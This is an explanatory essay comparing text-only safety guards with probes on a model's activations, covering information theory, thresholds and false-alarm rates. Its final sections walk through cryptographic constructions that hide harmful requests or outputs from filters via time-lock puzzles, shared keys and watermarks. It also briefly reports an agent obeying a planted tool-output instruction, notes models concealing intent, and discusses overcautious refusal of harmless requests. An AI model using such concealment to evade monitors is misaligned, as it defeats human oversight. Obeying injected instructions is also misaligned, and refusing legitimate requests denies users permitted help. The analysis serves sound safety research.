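# When reading a model's internals helps a safety filter, and when it adds nothing

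## Safety filters and what each level of access shows them

A safety filter is a rule that accepts, blocks or replaces a language model's input or output to prevent harm. Developers use filters because models trained to refuse dangerous requests still answer some of them, and also refuse some harmless ones. Some filters read only text, while others also read the numbers that the model computes as it processes the text. Researchers disagree about how much those numbers help.

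Much current practice goes back to *Llama Guard* (2023), by Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta. They fine-tuned a language model to read a conversation and a list of forbidden categories, then output "safe" or "unsafe". A separate classifier like this, which judges harm from the text alone, is a text guard. In their example, a user asks "How do you buy a tiger in America?" and the assistant suggests stealing one from the zoo. The guard should label the question safe and the reply unsafe, under criminal planning. An unsafe question can also get a safe reply. As *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) notes, a refusal and a harmful answer may follow the same prompt and still need opposite labels, so a filter's designer has to decide which text the filter is judging.

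### From text to activations to a reply

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In every layer an attention step mixes in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at "America" can come to reflect "buy" and "tiger" as well. A small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their result to what is already there. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues write this, leaving out normalisation, as

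$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$. The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations, and there are a lot of them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and holds 4,096 numbers per token after each one, so a nine-token question about tigers yields about 1.2 million.

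After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats. Attention runs only backwards, so a vector cannot reflect tokens that come after it. Chat software wraps the user's words in fixed marker tokens, the last of which opens the assistant's turn. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, therefore read activations at two positions. One is the last token of the user's request, the earliest position whose vector can reflect the whole request. The other is the last marker before the reply, whose vector the model uses to draw its first token.

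A filter on the prompt can act before the model writes anything, but it cannot take the response into account. A filter on the finished response can, but the user either waits for the verdict or has already read the text. Streaming filters work during generation. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a text guard in two versions, one that judges a whole prompt or response and one that scores each token as it arrives. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a report from the developer Anthropic, describes an "exchange classifier" that checks the prompt first and then keeps scoring the growing reply alongside it, since a reply can look harmless when read without the question.

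### What each level of access shows

In the tiger example, a filter that can read only the text has the question's eight words and, once the model has answered, the answer. The text doesn't show whether the model nearly produced a different answer.

Token probabilities show which other words the model could have chosen. The model may have put 60% on opening with "You" and 30% on "Sorry", but the user sees only "You". *ProbGuard* (2026) presents a filter that uses the probabilities from the first ten steps of a reply to estimate how likely the rest is to be unsafe.

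Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. A filter that receives this reasoning might find that it discusses state laws on exotic pets, or connects the question to an earlier one about zoo fences. The reasoning is still text, and it may not record everything that shaped the answer.

Activations are the 1.2 million numbers. What each one represents is not known in advance, so someone has to find which combination tracks harm, usually from labelled examples. Gradients measure how much a chosen quantity would change if another number changed slightly, such as how much the word "tiger" raises the probability of a refusal. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produced. They are the same for every request, so on their own they contain no information about this one, but anyone who has them can run the model on the question, recompute all of the above, change activations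 partway through and see how the reply changes.

Papers define these levels differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses "white-box" only for full access, including weights, gradients and fine-tuning, and calls partial access, such as to activations or sampling probabilities, "grey-box". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, follow that scheme and count written reasoning as black-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has logs and system prompts but no access to internals. A coarser distinction is enough for filters. A filter has black-box access if it sees only the model's input and output text, and white-box access if it can also read the model's weights, activations or gradients. Access to token probabilities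 falls between the two.

### How a text guard and a probe produce a score

A text guard outputs a word, but the probabilities behind that word can also be used as a score. Inan and colleagues take the score from the probability of the guard's first output token. For Llama Guard 3, a later version, Mishra and colleagues use log P(unsafe) − log P(safe), so a guard that gives 20% to "unsafe" and 80% to "safe" scores about −1.4, and one that gives them equal probability scores 0. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a guard that answers "Yes" or "No" to whether there is a risk. To compute a score, it adds up the probabilities of each word's spelling variants among the most likely tokens, then compares the two totals.

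A text guard is a language model with its own activations, separate from those of the model it protects. It gives the same conversation the same score no matter which model that is.

A probe is a small classifier trained on the protected model's activations. In its linear form it computes

$$\text{score} = w \cdot a + b$$

where $a$ is the activation vector at some layer and position, $w$ is a vector of learned weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. The dot product multiplies each activation by its weight and sums the results. With only two activations, $a = (2, -1)$, $w = (0.8, 0.5)$ and $b = -0.4$, the score is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.7. If the threshold is 0.5, the filter flags the request. To find $w$ and $b$, researchers run the model on requests already labelled harmful or harmless, record the activations and fit the formula to the labels. There is an even simpler recipe, which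 Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, uses for his main probes: $w$ points from the average activation of the harmless examples to the average of the harmful ones.

The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds only a few thousand multiplications, whereas a text guard needs a second model. During generation, the probe applies the same formula at every token. Cunningham and colleagues convert the result to a probability. In training, they average the raw scores over a sliding window, because otherwise one token with an unusual activation could cause the filter to flag a whole reply. *PGuard* (2026) describes a filter that reads the model's activations on the prompt and at each generated token, with a separately calibrated threshold for each stage.

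### Thresholds, false alarms and rankings

Grading a filter requires a harm label for each item, which says whether the item is harmful or harmless and is taken as correct. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags, and recall is the share of harmful items that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never lowers them.

Suppose a filter with a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 90% receives 10,000 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones. It catches 9 of the harmful requests and raises 100 false alarms, so about one flag in twelve is correct. Most flags are wrong because harmful requests are rare, even though neither rate is bad. Operators therefore aim for false positive rates well below 1%. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system silently on Anthropic's production traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or five in 10,000.

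*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how the chance of a false alarm grows when a filter checks one harmless task several times. With a 5% false positive rate per check and ten independent checks, the probability of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Neighbouring steps of a real conversation are not independent, so the true figure will differ, but a per-step rate can badly understate how often users face false alarms.

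Researchers mostly report a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the filter scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it both convenient and misleading. If 100 of the 10,000 harmless requests score above all 10 harmful ones, and the other 9,900 score below them, the AUROC is 0.99. But an operator who can tolerate only 50 false alarms would catch no harmful requests, because the threshold would have to be above all their scores.

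On a test of whether inputs describe high-stakes situations, a monitor that Gao built from activations and text features reached an AUROC of 0.957 but caught 64% of the positive cases at a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm limit. Part of the shortfall comes from caution. Gao required 95% confidence that false alarms would stay within the limit and had only 69 negative examples to set the threshold with, so the monitor flagged under 1% of the negatives. That requirement is reasonable, but meeting it takes many examples. Certifying any threshold at 5% takes at least 59 independent harmless cases, and by the same formula, 0.05% takes about 6,000.

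The same work includes a starker case, in which an AI agent reads a planted instruction in a tool's output. One monitor predicted whether the agent would carry out the instruction, with an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts. At the 5% budget, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did. Gao calls the test under-supported because it fell short of the 40 such cases required in advance, but missing all 38 is still much worse than the AUROC would suggest.

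A threshold can also fail because the requests change. Schwarz trained probes on ordinary harmful and harmless requests and set each threshold to catch about 95% of a held-out harmful set. On the broad test data, the Llama 3.1 8B probe had an AUROC of 0.998 and blocked none of 250 harmless prompts, many of them chosen to sound alarming. He then applied it unchanged to 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. It caught all 70 harmful requests but also blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate ones. The Llama model was a variant with modified refusals, but the probe on an unmodified Mistral 7B also blocked 69 legitimate requests.

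The probe still scored the harmful member higher in 58 of the 70 pairs. But it also scored the legitimate requests, as a group, above a threshold set on easier material. Choosing a new threshold on the matched pairs helped somewhat, but the average of the two error rates was still 33%. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also reports that thresholds do not carry over between datasets, and that on an independent prompt set its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

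### Harmful text, compliance and concealment

Discussions of white-box filters conflate three things that a filter's score might predict: whether the text is harmful, whether this particular model will comply, and whether the model is concealing something, such as a purpose that its output does not reveal.

The tiger question is harmless, but an overcautious model may still refuse it. A filter that predicts refusal would then predict the model's behavior correctly but wrongly flag the question as harmful. The model may instead answer fluently while deliberately misstating the law, which a text guard with no legal knowledge would not detect.

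Experiments also show that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to comply with it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined harmful requests that three chat models had wrongly accepted. At the last token of the request, the activations for these requests were mostly close to those for refused harmful requests, but at the last marker before the reply they were close to those for answered harmless requests. The researchers then added a question to a harmless request, asking whether it could cause harm. When they pushed the activations along a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, the model tended to change its answer from no to yes. Pushing along the direction that separates refused from accepted requests left the answer at no. The study covered only three models, of seven or eight billion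 parameters, but Mishra and colleagues found a similar division between the two positions across 15 models.

Compliance also varies between models, even though each prompt has a single harm label. Every pair of models in that later study disagreed about whether to refuse on at least 115 test prompts. Mishra and colleagues therefore treat a monitor's score as a weighted mixture of a judgment of the request and the model's plan to refuse. The more weight the plan has, the less useful the monitor is as a check on the model, because a persuasive framing that weakens the refusal also weakens the alarm, and a request that the model is entirely willing to answer raises no alarm.

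The case for reading a model's internals is most intuitive when the model may be concealing its intent, since it may have produced the output to hide that intent. Barez and colleagues list detecting hidden intents among the tasks that most need analysis of internal mechanisms. They add that when a probe flags deceptive reasoning, someone still has to intervene on the model to rule out a false alarm. But this argument does not carry over to ordinary filtering. According to Schwarz, whether a request is harmful depends on its text, the intent behind it and the context, including whether the person has authorization. The model receives only the text, so unless the text says who is asking or why, the model has no more evidence about either than the filter does.

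A safety filter has to predict an item's harm label. One view is that it can do this better by reading a model's internals than by reading the text, but only if the internals expose a quantity that settles whether the item is harmful (a sufficient statistic) or supply labels from which the filter can learn to tell harmful items from harmless ones.

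## Information, computation and labels: three ways internals could help

A filter would gain nothing from a model's activations if it had the prompt and response, unlimited computing power, and an exact rule for determining harm from the text. Real filters lack part of the model's input, cannot do the necessary computation, or have too few labels to learn what counts as harm. Activations can help with each of these problems.

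### Why an ideal filter gains nothing

A model's weights stay fixed after training, so the text determines the activations. In symbols, $A = g(X, Y)$, where $g$ is the pass through the layers. Sampling is random, but the sampled tokens are part of $Y$.

Take any white-box filter and write its decision as $r(x, y, a)$. A filter that reads only the text could compute the activations and apply the same rule:

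$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y, g(x, y))$$

The two filters make the same decision about every item, so they have the same recall, false positive rate and AUROC. Since $r'$ is one possible text rule, the best text rule is at least as good as the best white-box rule.

Information theory gives the same result. The entropy of a label, written Ent here, is the average uncertainty about it in bits. It is 1 bit if half the items are harmful and nothing else is known, and 0 if the answer is certain. The information that A adds to the text is the further drop in entropy from learning A:

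$$I(H; A \mid X, Y) = \mathrm{Ent}(H \mid X, Y) - \mathrm{Ent}(H \mid X, Y, A) = 0$$

It is zero because X and Y determine A, so learning A doesn't change any probability. This holds even if the filter has no access to the weights, as long as H concerns only the text. Whether "How do you buy a tiger in America?" is harmful does not depend on which model receives it, so a filter that already has the rule for harm gains no information from one model's internals.

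Researchers who study language with probes had this argument years earlier. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, considered BERT, a model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector reflecting its context. Others had trained probes on such vectors to find out how much BERT "knows" about grammar. By the data-processing inequality, no function of a sentence can contain more information about its grammar than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues added the mild assumption that no two sentences produce the same vectors. The vectors then determine the sentence, so they cannot contain less information either. With T for the grammatical label and S for the sentence,

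$$I(T; S) \ge I(T; \mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T; \mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T; S)$$

and all the terms must be equal.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that assumption for the kind of model that runs chatbots. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* shows that different inputs almost surely lead to different activations. They also found no two inputs with the same activations in billions of tests on six models, and recovered exact input texts from activations. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the proof treats activations as real numbers, while computers store them with finite precision. The main results concern the single vector after the last layer at the last token, so in principle even that vector contains the whole text.

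*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes external guards as blind to what happens inside the model and says they overlook an "information rich source of signal". If harm depends only on the text, this cannot be right in Shannon's sense of information, because the guard already has the whole text. But the internals could still make the information easier for a filter to extract.

### Inputs the filter does not receive

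A model's activations depend on everything in its input, and a filter may have only part of that. Many chat products place a system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, before the user's words. If the filter never receives the system prompt S, then $A = g(S, X, Y)$ and

$$I(H; A \mid X, Y) \le I(H; S \mid X, Y)$$

so activations can help, but no more than the system prompt itself would.

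Suppose users ask two services for the dose of a tiger sedative. One is for zoo veterinarians, and its rules permit an answer, while the other is a general chatbot whose rules forbid one. If each gets half the requests, a filter that reads only the question has one bit of uncertainty about the label, which is whether the rules permit an answer. The model's activations could remove all of that uncertainty, since the system prompt affects them, but it would be easier to give the filter the system prompt. Similarly, if the operator hides the model's written reasoning from the filter, it would be easier to show the filter that reasoning than to have it read the activations.

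When a filter has to predict what a model will do, the prompt alone leaves out relevant information: the model's weights. Models differ in which prompts they refuse, so no rule that reads only the prompt can predict refusals correctly for all of them. Activations can help because they reflect the particular model's weights. A filter with a copy of the weights and enough computing power could calculate the activations itself, so reading them would give it no advantage. Even then, random sampling would leave some uncertainty. If the model gives a 60% probability to opening with "You", the activations can reveal that probability but not which word will be drawn.

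### Computation the filter cannot do

The filter $r'$ has to repeat the model's whole computation. Few real filters can do that, and Shannon's measure doesn't account for the difficulty. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure that does.

They start with a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, which is the set of rules available to the filter. Each rule $f$ takes an observation and returns a probability for each label. The family must also include rules that ignore the observation, so that extra data can never hurt the best rule. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average log loss that any rule in the family can approach, and usable information (they call it $\mathcal{V}$-information) is the reduction in that loss:

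$$\mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal{V}}(H \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](H)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to H) = \mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal{V}}(H) - \mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal{V}}(H \mid X)$$

Here $f[X](H)$ is the probability the rule assigns to the correct label, and $\mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal{V}}(H)$ is the lowest loss achievable without any observation. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon information.

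Suppose each text is just two bits, all four texts are equally common, and a text is harmful when exactly one bit is 1. So 01 and 10 are harmful, while 00 and 11 are harmless. The text settles the label, so the Shannon information is 1 bit. Now consider a filter that can only compute a weighted sum of the bits and convert it to a probability. Whatever the weights, the two harmful texts have the same average score as the two harmless ones. The filter therefore cannot get a lower log loss than by answering 50% every time, and the usable information is 0. But a small network can compute

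$$a = \max(0, x_1 + x_2) - 2\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

which is 1 for the harmful texts and 0 for the harmless ones. Given $a$, the same weighted-sum filter can get as close as it likes to a perfect prediction, so the usable information is 1 bit.

Processing raised the usable information from 0 to 1 bit without adding any Shannon information. The data-processing inequality holds for unlimited filters because they can process the original text $X$ into $t(X)$ themselves and then apply any rule $f$. A limited filter may be able to apply $f$ but not do the processing. In Xu and colleagues' example, an encrypted message contains the same information about its topic as the plain message, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a practical reader can use only the plain one. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features in general, which create no new information but can make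 existing information more usable.

Processing can also make information harder to use, as encrypting a message does. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear form may have high total information and low usable information. So a weighted-sum probe may do worse on activations than a text guard does on the words. For a filter that can read both, the quantity of interest is what A adds:

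$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(A \to H \mid X, Y) = \mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal{V}}(H \mid X, Y) - \mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal{V}}(H \mid X, Y, A)$$

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues developed this conditional version in *Conditional probing* (2021), in response to Pimentel and colleagues. Hewitt and colleagues agreed that BERT's vectors contain no more Shannon information than the sentence, but argued that probes should measure something else. A table that gives every sentence its own serial number has as much Shannon information as BERT's vectors but is far less useful.

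Their example also shows why the usual definition of a sufficient statistic asks too little. A summary T(A) of the activations is a sufficient statistic for harm if

$$P(H = 1 \mid T(A)) = P(H = 1 \mid X, Y, A)$$

T(A) is sufficient if, once the filter has it, neither the text nor the rest of the activations would change the filter's estimate. For a yes-or-no label, the most compact sufficient statistic is a single number, the probability of harm. But if the activations determine the text, then the full set of activations is also a sufficient statistic, and so is a unique serial number for each text. A model can therefore contain a sufficient statistic without making harm any easier for the filter to detect.

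Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020) define a stricter version of sufficiency in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*. A representation is $\mathcal{V}$-sufficient if no other representation gives the family $\mathcal{V}$ more usable information about the label. They prove that this is equivalent to some rule in $\mathcal{V}$ achieving the lowest possible loss from that representation. In the two-bit example, the text is sufficient but not $\mathcal{V}$-sufficient for the weighted-sum filter, while $a$ is both.

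Activations can help a filter even if they don't fully determine the label. If half the texts are harmful and one activation matches the label 90% of the time, it provides about 0.53 bits of information about the label, which is a large gain for a filter that could otherwise only guess.

How much this matters depends on what the filter can compute. A weighted sum over words is a very weak filter, but a text guard has layers that can compute much more than the two-bit rule. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that no efficient prompt filter exists for some models, but such results don't establish how often ordinary harmful requests exceed a text guard's abilities.

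### Labels and the parity example

Usable information is defined by the best rule in the filter's family, but in practice the filter has to learn a rule from labelled examples. Xu and colleagues prove that estimates of usable information become more accurate with larger samples, and that richer families generally need more examples. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) therefore compares representations by how hard it is to learn a good rule from them, for example by measuring the loss after training on a given number of examples.

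Pimentel and colleagues found that having too few training examples can make a more informative representation look worse than a less informative one. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech, because they identify the word. But the trained probes predicted part of speech better from BERT in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the estimated information was 0.13 bits lower for BERT than for fastText. The researchers attribute the negative results to the difficulty of learning from limited training data.

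Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, measured all three kinds of shortfall in one system. Their controller decides whether a model should answer, refuse or ask for clarification. It sees only a few on/off features that a second network (a sparse autoencoder) extracts from the activations. They compare its loss with the lowest loss possible given the full situation, and divide the excess into three parts:

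$$\text{excess loss} = \text{information gap} + \text{accessibility gap} + \text{fitting gap}$$

The information gap remains even with the best possible rule that uses those features. The accessibility gap is the extra loss from allowing only certain kinds of rules, and the fitting gap is the extra loss from not finding the best rule among them. With 16 features from the model Qwen2.5, the three gaps were 0.060, 0.047 and 0.022 on a loss scale from 0 to 1. In a separate comparison, the average fitting gap fell from 0.130 to zero as the training sample grew from 16 cases to all 144 in the population.

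More training cannot close the information gap. In another model, both features were off for two requests, although human raters preferred to help with one and refuse the other, which asked for fabricated supporting documents. A rule that uses only those features must treat the requests the same way, but a filter that reads the text can treat them differently. White-box filters often reduce activations to a few numbers, so one that doesn't also read the text can have less information than a text filter. The figures come from ratings of recorded responses to synthetic situations, so they don't estimate how often real filters fail for each reason.

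A made-up example separates computation from labels more cleanly. Suppose each text is 100 random bits and harm is the parity of a secret set of 20, so a text is harmful if an odd number of those 20 bits are 1. Someone who knows 19 of the 20 still has only a 50% chance of guessing the label, because the last bit can reverse it. As in the two-bit case, a weighted sum of the text's bits gives the filter no usable information about the label, however many labeled texts it receives.

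Now suppose the model has 4,096 binary units and one of them equals the parity. That unit is a sufficient statistic, and a filter that reads a single unit could be perfect. It doesn't know which unit to read, so it tests them all against labelled texts and discards any that give a wrong answer. If the other 4,095 units are unrelated to harm, each matches a given label half the time. The expected number of wrong units that still fit after $k$ labels is

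$$\frac{4{,}095}{2^k}$$

The expected number of wrong units that fit all the labels is about 64 after 6 labels, 1 after 12 and 0.001 after 22. The chance that at least one wrong unit fits is still about 63% with 12 labels, but at most 0.1% with 22.

One of the 4,096 units has the exact answer, but without labels the filter cannot tell which one. Identifying the unit takes 12 bits and each label provides at most one, so the filter needs at least about 12 labels unless someone gives it the unit's number. In this example, the filter therefore needs both a sufficient statistic and supervision.

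If no unit equals the parity, access to the units adds nothing for this filter. The filter can at least detect this, because after 22 labels probably no unit will match them all.

Dubois and colleagues call a $\mathcal{V}$-sufficient representation $\mathcal{V}$-minimal if no rule in the family can give different predictions to examples with the same label. The 4,096 units do not meet this condition, since most of them split the harmful texts at random and so may fit a few labels by luck. If the filter saw only the parity unit, no rule could fit the training labels by luck and then fail on new texts.

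The advantage of white-box access in this example also depends on the filter's limits. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* describes the standard way to learn a parity from correct labels. If one text is the bit-by-bit sum of two others, with 1 + 1 counted as 0, its label is the sum of their labels. So Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, can work out the label of any new text from about 100 labelled ones. A text filter that can do this needs no access to the model, and 100 labels may be easy to get.

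Even a text filter with unlimited computing power would need more labels than the white-box filter. There are about 5 × 10²⁰, or roughly 2⁶⁹, ways to choose 20 bits out of 100, so the text filter needs at least about 69 labels to identify the right set. The white-box filter has to choose among only 4,096 candidates. The proof that an ideal filter gains nothing still holds, because the ideal filter already knows which 20 bits matter. The model provides a short list of candidate rules, which someone without the weights could not work out from the text.

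Wrong labels make the difference much larger. Suppose a random quarter of the labels are wrong. Gaussian elimination adds up many labels to classify one text, so the errors accumulate. A formula in the paper on noisy parity shows that the sum of just ten labels is wrong 49.95% of the time, and a typical sum here would contain about fifty. The paper's algorithm for noisy labels takes time that grows almost exponentially with the number of bits. The white-box filter can choose the unit that agrees with the most labels. The right unit agrees with about 75% of them and the wrong ones with about 50%, so fewer than 200 labels are enough to find the right unit with 99% probability.

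Real activations are harder to tell apart, because many of them partly track harm. Suppose one unit responds to alarming words and matches the label for 95% of the training texts. The chance that it matches all the labels in a correctly labeled sample is about 32% with 22 labels, and falls to 1% only with 90. A filter that used this unit would lose little accuracy on similar texts, but it could fail completely where harmful and harmless requests use the same words, much as Schwarz's probes did on his matched pairs.

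### What exposing supervision can mean

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that filters with a limited number of queries may leave some harmful outputs when a model doesn't expose the structure relevant to harm and the filter has no direct access to harm labels. They only sketch their proofs, and their experiments don't test access to internals, because the filter they call "white-box-inspired" reads no activations. It combines keywords with response length and a rough measure of confidence. With 64 queries per prompt on a small Llama model, it left 29% of outputs harmful by their keyword test, compared with 26% for the black-box filter. But their argument still raises the question of how a model's internals could supply labels.

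In the most literal case, the model's weights or an attached memory would contain example texts and someone's labels for them. In the parity example, 22 such pairs would be enough to find the right unit. But training on labelled data changes the weights and doesn't normally leave a readable list of the examples. If the developer still has the original dataset, a text filter can learn from it without access to the model.

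A developer could also train the model to produce a harm score, as developers of text guards do with the probability of the word "unsafe". If the people building the filter know where this score is, they need no labels to find it, though they still need some to set a threshold and check for errors. The filter inherits the developer's definition of harm and any mistakes in the training labels. White-box access helps only if the model doesn't output the score, because otherwise a black-box filter could use it too.

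Finally, an operator could use the model's own refusals as labels. The operator runs the model on many unlabelled requests, marks the refused ones as harmful and the answered ones as harmless, and trains a probe on the result. This avoids labelling by hand, but refusals appear in the output text, so a text filter can be trained on the same labels. White-box access may still reduce the number of examples needed, as it does with ordinary labels.

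Refusals also label what the model did, rather than whether the text was harmful. Suppose the parity model correctly decides whether to refuse for 75% of texts. If its mistakes were random, they would act like the wrong labels above, and fewer than 200 examples would be enough to find the harm unit. But if another unit determines whether the model refuses, that unit matches every label, while the harm unit matches only 75%. The filter will then select the refusal unit, and more examples will only strengthen the evidence for that choice. Real chat models also represent harm and refusal separately, so a probe trained on refusals may learn to predict refusal rather than harm. To find the harm unit, the filter needs labels that can differ from the model's decisions, such as labels from human reviewers.

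## The view that a filter outside the model cannot suffice

The strongest argument for white-box access comes from cryptography. Ball and colleagues conclude from five theorems that no filter outside a model's architecture and weights can make the model safe. They argue that a filter has to use much less computing power than the model it protects, or the operator would do better to spend the money on a second model. The model can therefore run computations that the filter cannot, and an attacker can hide a harmful request behind one of them.

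*Safety Beyond the Interface* gives a more practical version of this view. Instructions planted in a prompt take over the model's attention, so the attack has already succeeded by the time an output filter checks the response. But blocking the response still protects the user from harm, and a prompt filter may catch the planted instructions earlier. The cryptographic argument is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on when the filter runs.

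### A request that only the model has time to read

In the first theorem, the filter must accept nearly all prompts from an innocent source, a language model that imitates ordinary users. Without this condition, a filter could succeed by rejecting everything. The filter's designers may query the protected model as much as they like during training.

The attacker uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a chosen amount of time to solve, however many processors the solver has. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the standard one in 1996. The creator picks two large primes $p$ and $q$, multiplies them to get $n$, and picks a starting number $r$. The solution is

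$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

The solver has to square $r$ a total of $t$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$ each time. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors don't seem to help. The creator knows $p$ and $q$, so they can replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. With $n = 7 \times 11 = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 100$, the solver squares 100 times and gets 9. The creator divides $2^{100}$ by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$, finds a remainder of 16, and gets 9 after four squarings.

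The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The result looks like random bits to anyone without time to solve the puzzle. A language model uses random bits to choose its words, so the attacker runs the innocent source with the encrypted bits in place of its random numbers. If the source is equally likely to write "lily" or "rose", a 0 could select "lily" and a 1 "rose". The prompt reads like a long message about gardening, and its wording follows the same statistics as any other message from that source. Ball and colleagues construct a model that recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

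Theorem 1 states that if time-lock puzzles exist, no filter that runs much faster than this model can tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones. Formally, the model takes roughly $t$ steps per token, and the theorem covers every filter that takes far fewer than $t^\varepsilon$ steps, for some fixed $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The prompt still contains the hidden request in Shannon's sense, but it gives the filter almost no usable information about that request.

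The theorem applies only if the filter is "substantially cheaper than the model it guards" (MIT lecture notes, 2026). If $\varepsilon$ were 1/2 and $t$ were a trillion, it would apply only to filters with far fewer than a million steps. A text guard with a hundredth of the model's parameters isn't that limited in total computation. But the puzzle depends on steps that must happen one after another, and the difference in those can be very large. A 32-layer guard that outputs one word runs 32 layers in sequence, while a 100-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning runs a million. Such a model would probably write the decrypted request in its reasoning, though, where a text filter could read it if the operator allowed that.

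The construction also has practical limits. At common key sizes, the puzzle includes two numbers of about 2,048 bits each. If each word carries about five bits, those numbers alone need more than 800 words. In the formal proof, the hidden message is only a few bits long and selects from a list of harmful requests stored in the model.

Ball and colleagues admit that their model may seem contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They mention a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in which the attackers stole over 60 million dollars. They also argue that a filter imposed from outside by a regulator has to work for every model, so a single counterexample is enough. That is a good argument against a universal guarantee, but an operator with one particular model needs to know how often its filter fails, and an existence proof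 doesn't show this.

### Keys, outputs and rewritten prompts

Theorems 2 and 3 drop the time limit but require cooperation between the attacker and the model. In Theorem 2 they share a secret key, so ordinary encryption can replace the puzzle. The result then covers every filter that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key length. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In Theorem 3 the model has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a request, and keeps the private key needed to decrypt it. The filter also knows the public key but can't use it to decrypt the request. This result needs the stronger assumption that public-key encryption exists.

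In all three theorems, the model answers the hidden request openly. If the gardening message hides a request for bomb instructions, the response contains bomb instructions, which a text guard on the output could recognize. So these theorems show that a prompt filter alone cannot suffice, but the case against outside filters in general depends on Theorem 4.

Theorem 4 concerns outputs and again assumes time-lock puzzles. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct a second model that hides harmful content in its choice of words, as the attacker did with the prompt. No efficient filter can tell the second model's outputs from the first's, even if the filter has more time than the model. The filter must decide before it could solve the puzzle, but whoever receives the text can solve it later.

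In Theorem 4, a "harmfulness oracle" determines which outputs are harmful. It stands in for what happens when someone uses the output in the world, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it. Ball and colleagues choose the oracle together with the model, so that the oracle opens the puzzle and evaluates its contents. The theorem therefore shows that some definition of harm defeats every efficient filter, but it leaves open whether the definitions that operators use do so.

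Theorem 5 covers filters that may rewrite a prompt as well as reject it. It assumes a watermark that survives a certain class of edits. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in text that someone with the key can detect. The attacker puts the watermark in an innocent-looking prompt, and the model produces harmful output whenever it detects the watermark. A filter limited to those edits can neither recognize the watermark nor remove it. The formal statement requires the attacker and the model to share the secret key, but the informal statement omits this condition.

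### The conference version

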